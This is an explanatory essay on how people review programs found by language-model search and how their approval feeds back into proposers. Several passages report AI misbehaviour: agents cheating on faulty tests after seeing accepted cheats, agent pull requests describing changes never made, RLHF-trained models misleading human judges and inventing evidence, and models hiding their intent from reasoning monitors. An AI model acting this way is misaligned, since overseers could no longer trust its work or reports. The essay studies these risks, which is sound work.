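The rule works because the smallest item has size 20, so a bin with less than 20 units left can never take another item. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have 55 and 90 units free. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves 15 units that no item can use. The evolved rule uses the second bin, which leaves 50 units and keeps the first bin's 55 units for an item that fits better. This helps only if enough items follow. With 500 items, c12 used about 2% fewer bins than best fit, but with fewer than 90 items best fit did better on average.

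Herrmann and Pallez checked their reading by writing a simplified rule with just the two thresholds. It used as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of 1,000 test cases and differed by one bin in the rest. So c12 comes close to passing their test, although the list makes sense only once a reader notices that an empty bin is always available.

### A short formula that resists reading

The rule known as c14 is for bins of capacity 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, with most sizes around 40. It is much shorter than c12. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it first calculates

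f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where c is the most free space in any bin, normally the 100 units of an empty one. It then makes the score negative for every bin except those that the item would fill exactly.

Without its last line, the code would be easy to describe but would pack terribly. It would use an exact fit if there was one and would otherwise almost always open a new bin. The last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. For an item of size 40, a bin with 80 units free gets a final score of 28.2 if the bin before it has 60 units free, but 0 if the bin before it also has 80. The rule works because of this line, although nothing about packing suggests that a bin's neighbour should matter.

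Herrmann and Pallez could get no further by reading c14's code, so they compared its decisions with those of worst fit on 50,000 items. When both rules used a bin that already held something, they usually picked the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would not have, mainly when the old bin would have had less than about 20 units left. As an approximation, c14 puts an item in a bin it fits exactly if there is one, otherwise in the emptiest used bin that would keep more than about 20 units free, and otherwise in a new bin. The code contains no number larger than 3, so nobody could find the threshold of about 20 units by looking for it there.

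The two researchers noticed from c14's formula that the last line favours bins that are nearly empty or that come after a fuller one, and this gave them the idea of comparing c14 with worst fit. Their conclusion that they had to study c14 as they would a black box is therefore slightly too strong. But the code only suggested an experiment, and they say they report only the experiments that succeeded.

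Common measures of simplicity favor c14, the rule that experts could not interpret, over c12. Cyclomatic complexity, which goes up with each branch in the code, is 11 for c12's scoring function and 1 for c14's. A search that rewarded low complexity would therefore have preferred c14.

Comments don't necessarily help either. Herrmann and Pallez print a rule for Weibull items from the Evolution of Heuristics system, which evolves written ideas together with code. One line's comment says its term is "to penalize large bins", but the line adds 0.8 to the score of a bin whose free space is more than four times the item's size, and 0.3 to any other bin's score. The highest score wins, so this favours large bins. The rule still beats best fit on these items, so its performance gave no sign that the comment was wrong.

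### The dispute over interpretability

Herrmann and Pallez replaced both evolved rules with a single recipe with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the tightest-fitting bin if that would leave at most *a* units free. Otherwise it goes into a bin that would have more than *b* units free, chosen by a simple method such as first fit or worst fit, or into a new bin if no such bin exists.

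For the evenly spread items, the recipe with first fit, a = 5 and b = 24 used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average. For the Weibull items, worst fit with a = 1 and b = 21 used 0.12% fewer than c14, practically a tie. All their experiments, including the search for good thresholds, can run on a laptop within minutes, whereas FunSearch needed about a million samples from a language model.

The recipe is also easier to adapt. Like c12 and c14, each pair of thresholds suits one distribution of items, but a person who knows why the recipe works can guess that b should be close to the size of the smallest common item. Someone adapting c14 to new items would not know which exponent to change.

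Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) showed how badly such adaptation was needed. In *Beyond the Hype*, they ran five evolved rules and five standard methods on 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall and c12 came second. c14 came last on every dataset, often by a wide margin, and won only one problem. The short FunSearch rule that the original paper printed with hand-written comments won outright on one dataset but came eighth overall, so being easy to read did not mean a rule would generalise.

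The respectable result for c12 makes sense once a reader understands the code. Many of the datasets have bins with a capacity of 1,000 or more. Most placements in those bins leave more than 21 units free, so most bins get the same score and c12 becomes something close to first fit. The failure of c14 is much harder to foresee from the code. Sim and colleagues discovered it by running the rule on new problems.

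Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed less than this criticism might suggest. They wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", by which they meant easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That comparison is useful for cap sets, because a computer search usually produces a long list of vectors. In the review *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) is sceptical of FunSearch's promise for mathematics, but grants that the researchers could not have spotted the symmetry that improved their cap set results if the system had been opaque.

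The same comparison is less informative for bin packing, because a packing rule has to respond to each new item. The realistic alternative to code is therefore a neural network or a method that people designed. c12 is a far better explanation of what it does than a neural network would be, but c14 is only a little better.

The original researchers also got the main strategy right. Herrmann and Pallez confirm that the evolved rules place an item only where it fits tightly or where the bin has plenty of room. They add the thresholds, the reason the strategy works, and a simpler rule that does at least as well. They admit that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs, though they don't count this as an insight from the language model. It is still a benefit, because people search harder for something they know exists.

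They also object that nobody seems to have studied these particular distributions before, so beating best fit on them did not solve an established open problem. Among the papers citing FunSearch that they examined, they found none that built on the evolved rules. Both points are reasons not to call the rules a mathematical discovery, but they don't show that the rules were useless or weaken the evidence for the modest claim about readability. A reviewer would be wrong only if they treated that claim as evidence that someone understands c14.

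### Experiments on what sways reviewers

Nobody designed c14 to impress a reader, and its published code has no comments. To find out whether the text accompanying code can persuade reviewers to accept bad programs, researchers would need to give people flawed programs, vary the accompanying text at random and count the flaws the reviewers miss. A false comment can easily sway language models that judge code, but there is less evidence on people, and most of it concerns outcomes other than missed flaws.

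The most relevant experiment is a study by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). In it, 385 developers each decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while the label had no statistically supported effect. Because the researchers assigned these conditions themselves, the result shows that complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions, even though few people would call complex code attractive.

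In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers first tried to solve a short coding problem alone, then received an AI-written solution with or without comments. The researchers measured how similar each person's final answer was to the AI's. Comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, whatever their level of expertise. This is the most direct evidence that unscored text affects what people do with a program. But the comments may have had this effect because they helped programmers understand the code, and people can adopt code without missing a flaw in it.

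Information about the author can also affect how people rate a program. In a study by Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. Labels showed whether the author was at the most junior level or a senior one called Principal, and whether the author had used AI.

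The AI label made no detectable difference. The senior label had a small effect, raising the combined rating of quality, readability and security by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. It also raised the readability rating on its own, although the text was identical, so a person's rating of readability is partly a judgement about who wrote the code. The number of comments didn't depend on the author's rank, so the label may have changed reviewers' opinions without changing how hard they looked for problems. Butler and colleagues didn't report how many of the bugs people found.

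In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but a label told reviewers that an AI had generated certain passages. Reviewers spent longer looking at those passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. But the length of their eye movements, which shrinks when someone reads closely, stayed about the same, so the extra time did not mean more thorough reading.

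The label in this experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it to guide their review. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against, others as documentation. The researchers had put faults into the files but chose not to score whether anyone found them.

In the other experiment, by Tang and colleagues, 28 students repaired code that a language model had written. Rahman and colleagues report that students who knew where the code came from checked it more in some respects and did better at the task. This suggests that framing can change how well people deal with errors, but the sample is small and repairing code differs from approving it. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-made.

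The effect of labelling code as machine-made varied across these studies, with people becoming stricter, more careful or slower, or not changing at all. Familiarity with AI tools may explain some of the differences, since almost all of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, while Huang and colleagues ran their study before such tools were common.

Reviewers report larger differences when asked about themselves. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 64.9% said they start out trusting a change less if an AI wrote it. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. More than half said working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI's change, while 28.5% said so of a person's.

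Those are sensible policies, but people may not follow them. Butler and colleagues mention an earlier eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's picture and only 2% said they had. Reviewers who say comments don't influence them could be wrong in the same way.

### Pull requests from AI agents

Field studies cover far more code than experiments do. They are mostly about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that come with a written description. The project's maintainers can merge or close each one. AI agents now write both the change and the description, so their pull requests might show whether maintainers are more likely to approve a well-presented change.

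Two studies drew on the same collection of agents' pull requests from popular projects. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the descriptions and outcomes of 33,596 of them. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that did not match the code in a subset of 23,247. The table combines their results and gives the median time until someone merged or closed a pull request.

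| Agent | Typical description | Mismatched descriptions | Merged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Headings and lists | 0.8% | 82.6% | about 1 minute |
| Cursor | Plain text, polite | 4.5% | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 0.9% | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Little structure | 0.4% | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with code samples | 8.7% | 43.0% | 13 hours |

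The agent with the most structured descriptions also had the most pull requests merged, but this doesn't show that structure persuades maintainers. The five agents compared also differ in how much code they change, which tasks people give them and which projects they work on. Codex, for instance, made smaller changes than most. Watanabe and colleagues say that their results don't support causal claims.

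A median of one minute also leaves little time for a description to persuade anyone. The decision often may not have involved a second person. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account opened and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. A merge in such a project shows that someone wanted the change, but it reveals almost nothing about what convinced a reader.

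Pull requests whose descriptions don't match the code look like better evidence, because the description is wrong whatever the agent's style. Gong and colleagues found 406 of them, and maintainers accepted 28.3%, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Almost half of the mismatches that the researchers classified by hand were descriptions of changes the agent had never made. Taken at face value, the acceptance rates suggest that reviewers notice false descriptions and reject pull requests because of them.

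Most of that gap comes from one agent, Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Maintainers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, they accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Gong and colleagues recommend looking for warning signs such as empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Many of the rejected pull requests were probably unfinished, and a maintainer would have closed them even with an honest description.

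The association held when the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they didn't adjust for whether the agent had finished its work. Their automatic measure is also rough. In a validation sample, about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms, and it missed nearly half of the real mismatches. It mainly compares the description's length, the kinds of file it mentions and the type of task with the actual change, so a description with a false account of why the code works would usually pass.

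### When maintainers turn down working code

Maintainers judge pull requests on more than whether the code works, but their other reasons for rejecting them mostly have nothing to do with presentation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agents' pull requests in its sample and 91.0% of comparable human ones. Most rejections came from the project's circumstances. For example, someone else had already made the change, the author had only wanted to test something, or the pull request was too big.

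Other studies also show that the rejection of a pull request is weak evidence of bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises one in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failed builds or tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent. These figures cover both code that passed its tests and code that failed them, so they don't show how often maintainers reject working code.

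Watanabe and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers frequently rejected correct code because its author had not explained it well enough. An agent that explained its changes better would then get more of them merged without writing better code. This is usually good, because maintainers have to work with the code afterwards. But if nobody checks the explanation, a clear but wrong one would also help the agent get its changes merged.

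The field evidence also doesn't show reviewers letting through unusually bad AI code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined what happened after merges at one company. Developers followed up an AI-labelled change with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than they did after other changes. They also followed it with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were mostly just busier. This is a rough check because the study could not determine whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change. It also covers only bugs that someone noticed within two weeks.

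### How far this applies to discovered programs

A good evaluator catches many of the errors that reviewers of ordinary software have to find by reading. The experiments on reviewers therefore matter less for problems like cap sets and more for programs that have to work on cases the evaluator never tried, such as the bin packing rules. FunSearch's evaluator measured one of these rules, c14, correctly on the items it was given, but c14 came last on all 12 other datasets.

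Reviewers of ordinary code already spend much of their effort on things an evaluator would ignore. Khojah and colleagues cite a classification in which only about 15% of the changes that come out of code review affect what the program does. The rest concern things like structure and documentation. If people review discovered programs the same way, most of their feedback will be about text the evaluator doesn't score, however strong the evaluator is.

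The effect of complexity probably carries over best. Evolved programs can run to thousands of lines, and much of that code may do nothing, so reviewers will often face the conditions under which developers accepted more incorrect revisions. The evaluator will already have removed most programs that fail its tests. The remaining flaws are ones it can't detect, and a long program has more places where a reviewer could miss them. Short programs can have flaws too, as c14 shows, but a reviewer can see the whole program at once.

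The Microsoft engineers rated identical code as more readable when they believed a senior colleague had written it. It is less clear what this implies for discovered programs, which have no junior or senior author but do come with a score and often the name of a famous system. A record score might similarly lead reviewers to think a program is clearer or more general than it is. Unlike a job title, though, the score is evidence about performance, so reviewers should give it some weight. Nobody appears to have tested whether they give it too much.

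The pull request studies probably overstate how well reviewers would catch false comments in evolved code. A maintainer can quickly see that a change contains no tests even though its description mentions some. It takes longer to check a comment about why a setting helps the search, like those in AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program.

The reviewers also differed in time and motivation. Those in the eye-tracking experiment had up to ten minutes per file. Herrmann and Pallez are scheduling experts who doubted the published account from the start and could run as many experiments as they liked on a handful of short functions. An engineer who has to approve an evolved program this week falls somewhere between the two.

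An experiment on discovered programs would settle more than any of these comparisons. Researchers could take programs with a flaw that the evaluator missed, add plain or reassuring comments at random, and count how many reviewers approve them. If reassuring comments raised approval from 20% to 60%, as in the earlier invented example of persuasion, about 23 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 in each group. The studies with around 30 participants could therefore have missed effects large enough to matter, but the studies by Singh and Butler show that researchers can recruit hundreds of reviewers.

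## How reviewers' choices reach the proposer

Most searches use a frozen proposer, meaning a language model whose weights do not change during the search. Its output depends only on those weights, its prompt and chance. Reviewers' choices decide which programs survive, but they affect what a frozen proposer writes next only if they also change its prompt. Otherwise, someone has to change the weights, whether before the search, during it or in a later model.

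| Route | What changes | Human decisions behind it | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised instructions | Text in every later prompt | One per revision | Minutes to days | Documented |
| Accepted programs as seeds or examples | Code in later prompts | One per chosen program | Usually until the next run | Documented |
| Feedback text | Remarks in later prompts | None if code writes them, one per remark if a person does | Until a later prompt in the same run | Documented, mostly for automatic feedback |
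| Weight updates on reviewed outputs | The proposer's weights | Thousands of verdicts, or a model that predicts them | One training step or more | Possible, but known search systems use evaluator scores |
| Published programs in training data | The weights of a later model | One per publication | Months or years | Possible, apparently never traced |
| Preference training | The weights, before the search starts | Large sets of ratings, mostly of other kinds of output | None during the search | Documented for language models in general |

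### Approval that changes the prompt

Reviewers have the most direct influence when they rewrite the instructions, as the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often did when they restarted an experiment. AlphaEvolve inserts the user's text into every prompt, so one sentence from a reviewer can affect thousands of later programs. Google Cloud advises customers to include known good approaches and explicit instructions on what not to do. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that they never intervened in their own system's work on one mathematical problem, whereas people suggested Newton-type methods to AlphaEvolve for the same problem.

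The demonstration of *EvoMaestro*, the interface for steering a search while it runs, records such decisions in detail. One of the paper's co-authors spent about 16 hours over seven days on a traffic-routing problem for a computing cluster. He noticed that the best programs finished within 20 seconds although the limit was 50, and told the proposer to "continuously search until the exact moment before the 50s timeout". The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Combining the earlier best program with a different one gave about 45,000, and the best of more than 200 programs reached 45,800. Nobody ran the same search without him, so it isn't clear how much his advice contributed.

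His 65-character instruction supplied about 65 bits, since English text carries roughly one bit per character. Picking one program out of 20 supplies at most 4.3 bits. But the instruction was about the time limit, not what he finds convincing.

Another of his decisions did involve taste. One line of programs was improving more slowly than the rest. After discussing it with the interface's chat assistant, he concluded that the line added too much complexity for small gains, and he banned one of its programs from being a parent. The interface also drafts suggestions that users can accept or edit, so some of the "human" advice the proposer receives may come from a language model.

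Instructions can also change without any human judgement. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which a second language model rewrites the prompts. A prompt's rating is the highest score of any program written from it, so a prompt that encouraged persuasive comments would be rated highly only if it also led to a high-scoring program.

When a search reuses an accepted program, the proposer sees its full text, including any inherited comments. CodeEvolve begins by showing the proposer the initial program several times, and each reply becomes the root of a separate family. If a person chose the initial program, that choice affects every family. Later prompts can also contain a program's nearest ancestors and other programs as inspiration. *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a search that takes in pools of outside solutions.

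A seed can strongly steer a search. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to lower an upper bound in an inequality. They started from AlphaEvolve's published construction, which gave 1.50317, and reached 1.50313. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the system reached only 1.50681 without that seed, and that the 1.50313 construction looks very similar to AlphaEvolve's. Their own system, TTT-Discover, started from scratch and reached 1.50287 with a different construction. ThetaEvolve's seed was a record-holding list of numbers without comments, so this case is evidence about the influence of seeds, not about appeal to reviewers.

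Feedback text can reach the proposer within the same run. AlphaEvolve adds the evaluator's remarks to later prompts, and CodeEvolve keeps the logs of failed programs for the same use. Code generates this feedback, so it usually concerns crashes and broken constraints. It can reflect human taste if it includes a language model's remarks, as in the search for bijections.

### What frozen models do after seeing an accepted cheat

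Examples in a prompt can greatly change a frozen model's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with AI agents whose weights were fixed. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer.

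In the team experiments, agents could open a file of code their teammates had submitted. A label usually showed whether the automatic tests had accepted the code. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the information about it in the file. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, removing the labels reduced the number of cheaters only from 81 to 74 out of 84. In a third, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated as well. Approval affects how often agents cheat, but so does the example itself, because it contains a method that passes the test.

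The effect varied between models. When shown one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, compared with 9% without it, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

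These experiments differ from program search in several ways. Automatic tests or an AI reviewer accepted the cheats, which exploited a test rather than a reader. The results therefore show that frozen models respond to signs of what gets accepted, but not that they learn what people find persuasive. Vaid's agents also had to either cheat or fail, whereas a proposer can often raise its score honestly. Finally, a proposer usually starts afresh with each prompt, like the agents that received only notes, and those agents cheated little more than the others.

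A search may be more vulnerable in other respects. AlphaEvolve's sample prompt describes earlier programs as having performed well, which resembles an acceptance label, and a program that scores well by cheating can keep appearing in prompts for the rest of the run. If a reviewer misses a reward hack and uses the program as a seed, the next run starts with an accepted cheat in its prompts. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats have lasting effects when they enter a shared memory or a training set.

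### Systems that update weights during the search

A few systems train the proposer while it searches. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 earlier methods, of which only ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover do this. Both use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely, so whether the proposer learns about its reviewers depends on where the reward comes from.

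ThetaEvolve takes its reward from the evaluator. At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. A valid program's reward is its score, rescaled for some problems. Failures get fixed penalties, ranging from −0.1 for an invalid solution to −0.4 for an answer that contains no edit. Wang and colleagues also penalise any program that is equivalent to an earlier one apart from its comments. This stops the model from repeating old programs and from earning a reward by rewriting only the comments.

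TTT-Discover also trains on evaluator results, such as the bound a construction proves or the inverse of a program's running time. It makes 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, 25,600 in all, at a cost of about $500 per problem. At ten minutes per attempt, human review would take more than 4,000 hours, so a team that wanted to train on human approval at this scale would need a model that predicts that approval.

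Human ratings would also be a poor fit for TTT-Discover's training objective. The search needs one excellent program rather than a good average, so an attempt with reward R counts in proportion to e^(βR), where β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. If β is 3, an attempt with a reward of 2 counts about 20 times as much as one with a reward of 1. This weighting is useful if the rewards are reliable, but a program that a human reviewer overrated by one point would count about 20 times as much as it should.

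Experts reviewed TTT-Discover's results only after training had ended. The organisers of a competition for fast GPU code noted that TTT-Discover's record-setting program stored some values at lower precision, which the task allowed, but warned that this could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The evaluator had not penalised the program for this risk, and the warning came too late to affect the model's weights. Lee and colleagues write that systems of this kind discard their weight updates once they have solved the task.

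Training on scores can still change the comments by accident. TTT-Discover adjusts the probability of the whole answer, including its reasoning and comments, so a phrase that appears in a high-scoring program becomes slightly more likely. Over hundreds of attempts, the upward and downward adjustments to a phrase that doesn't affect the score should roughly cancel out, leaving only random drift that contains no information about readers.

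Other teams train only part of the system. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a small model that learns to give strategic guidance from the evaluator's feedback, while the stronger model that writes the solutions stays frozen. *PACEvolve++* (2026) also trains an adviser and leaves the coding to other models. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), the model that carries out the task is frozen too. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes EvoTune, which instead keeps refining the language model with solutions from the search. None of these systems appears to train on human approval.

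Nothing technical stops a developer from adding reviewers' approval to the reward. ThetaEvolve's training also made its model better at problems it had not trained on. If the reward had included approval, a habit of pleasing reviewers might have carried over to new problems too.

### From one search to the next proposer

Searches can also produce training data for later models. Lee and colleagues ran an open-source search on 371 tasks with a large Qwen model as the proposer. After filtering, they had 156,731 steps, each with a prompt, a parent program and the new program. They then trained smaller models to write the new program when given the prompt. On 22 tasks that were not in the training data, the smaller models did 10.22% better on average than before this training.

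Lee and colleagues chose the training steps by score, mainly using the 61,802 in which the new program improved on its parent. On a number theory problem where lower results are better, training an 8-billion-parameter model on the improving steps lowered its result from 0.404 to 0.381, while training it on all the steps raised it to 0.492.

Human approval played no part in this choice. But the smaller models learned to reproduce the full text of the programs, so they could also pick up the larger model's habits in writing comments and choosing names. In one variant, Lee and colleagues marked improving steps as good and worsening steps as bad, and trained on both. A reviewer's accept-or-reject verdicts could replace those marks with little change to the method, though no published search system appears to have tried this.

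Published programs could reach later proposers less deliberately, because companies train language models on public code. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for example, have released the record-setting programs from their searches. If researchers prefer to publish programs they understand, later models will train on programs that people have selected for appeal. This would take at least as long as training and releasing a new model. The effect is probably weak, since evolved programs make up a tiny part of public code. Nobody appears to have traced the influence of an evolved program on what a later proposer writes.

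### Training on approval before the search

Preference training draws on far more human judgement than the choices people make around a search. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The second model can score any number of answers that nobody has read. A proposer trained this way shows the resulting habits from the first program it proposes in a search, even if nobody reviews that search.

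*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed experimentally how this kind of training can go wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The researchers first studied how people check programs, and found that participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the researchers instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

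They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on this reward. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote for 250 problems before and after the training. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

The training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but it raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, false acceptances rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Even if the students had accepted every correct program, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only 3.4 before training and 2.1 after. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the change.

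The trained model's incorrect programs were also less readable. They had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find. Training on a stand-in for approval therefore produced code that people couldn't follow, rather than attractive code. This fits the finding that developers accept more incorrect revisions when code is complex.

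The reward in this part of the study came from tests, so the results show what happens when a model trains on the same checks its reviewers use. An evaluator with too few tests could cause the same problem without any human ratings. When Wen and colleagues trained on the full set of tests instead, the programs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

A second task used real human judgements. The model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. After training with a reward model fitted to people's judgements on this task, false acceptances rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, they rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented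 more convincing evidence. A program's explanatory comments are more like these arguments than like the code in the first task.

Both models were small and are now old, so these percentages are not estimates for current proposers. Later work suggests that models can learn to get around other kinds of checks. Vaid describes research by Baker and colleagues (2025), who added a monitor of a model's reasoning to its training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept exploiting its tasks but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models can also learn concealment when training penalises only their final actions, and that this concealment carries over to new tasks.

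### Training for solutions that people can check

Training against a judge can also make a model's work easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training whose aim is for a judge to accept a model's correct solutions and reject any incorrect ones that a similar model could write to fool it. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged them. Each round of training had two steps.

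1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so.

The next round trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions.

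People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers had also trained a comparison prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more accurate, but less accurate than those of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

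The same training also made the sneaky prover better at misleading people. Its mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The method was also sensitive to the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With about a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

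The prover trained for correctness alone suggests that updating a model's weights on evaluator scores could make its programs harder to read even if reviewers had no influence. But this needn't always happen. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover's program for packing circles was much simpler than a rival system's, although nothing in the reward used to train TTT-Discover favoured simplicity.

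The two experiments from 2024 differ in whether the judge changed during training. Wen and colleagues kept the same stand-in for human judgement throughout, so the model could keep exploiting the stand-in's weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues corrected their verifier in every round, which they could do because they knew the right answers. In a program search, the evaluator can supply right answers for what it measures, but not for the flaws it misses, and reviewers are there largely to find those flaws.

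## Ways to review programs without rewarding persuasion

A team can keep human review and still weaken the reward for persuasive text by controlling what reviewers read and how their decisions are used. Researchers have tested few of these measures on programs found by search, so most of the evidence comes from related work.

### Removing comments and names

Before anyone reads a program, software can delete its comments, standardise its layout and give its variables neutral names, so reviewers can't reward the text it removes. If the next run also starts from the stripped version, old comments can't spread just because they came with useful code. Stripping a program takes very little work, and running the evaluator again on the result shows whether the tool has broken anything.

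Suppose a search has produced a rule for choosing which waiting job a machine runs next. The machine runs the job with the highest score and finishes it before choosing again.

```python
def score(value, minutes, waited):
    # Best possible order: most value per minute first.
    efficiency = value / minutes
    # Fairness guarantee: no job waits forever.
    fairness_guarantee = 0.01 * min(waited, 60)
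    return efficiency + fairness_guarantee
```

The stripped version keeps the names of the three inputs, because the user chose those and not the proposer.

```python
def f(value, minutes, waited):
    a = value / minutes
    b = 0.01 * min(waited, 60)
    return a + b
```

A reviewer can still work out that `b` grows by 0.01 for each minute of waiting and stops at 0.6 after an hour. A job worth 1 that takes 10 minutes therefore starts with a score of 0.1 and never gets above 0.7. A new job worth 4 that takes 5 minutes scores 0.8 as soon as it arrives. If one like it arrives every five minutes, the first job never runs. Without the cap, the first job would overtake new arrivals after 70 minutes.

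So the comment about fairness is false. An evaluator that tests the rule on fixed batches of jobs would miss the problem, because the neglected job runs once the others stop arriving. The comment about the best order is half true. Taking jobs by value per minute minimises the total wait, weighted by value, if every job is there at the start, but it may not when jobs arrive at different times.

The false comment could also help a careful reviewer. According to the comment, no job waits forever, but the cap in the line below it makes that untrue. Nothing in the stripped version suggests that fairness was intended, so the reviewer has to think of endless waiting unaided. Stripping comments can therefore make errors harder to notice, which matters most for errors that the evaluator can't detect.

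Whether stripping helps depends on how common persuasive comments are. In the earlier made-up example, reviewers accepted 60% of flawed programs that had persuasive comments and 20% of those that didn't. Suppose stripped code is harder to follow, so that reviewers accept 40% of flawed programs whatever their original comments. Stripping then reduces mistakes only if more than half of the flawed programs had persuasive comments.

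Existing experiments give mixed evidence on whether stripping comments and descriptive variable names from a program helps people review it. Moon and colleagues found that language models judged programs more accurately without a "Correct code" comment than with one. But Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and variables called `a` and `b` may make code harder to review in a similar way. Neither experiment compared people's error rates on commented and stripped versions of the same evolved program.

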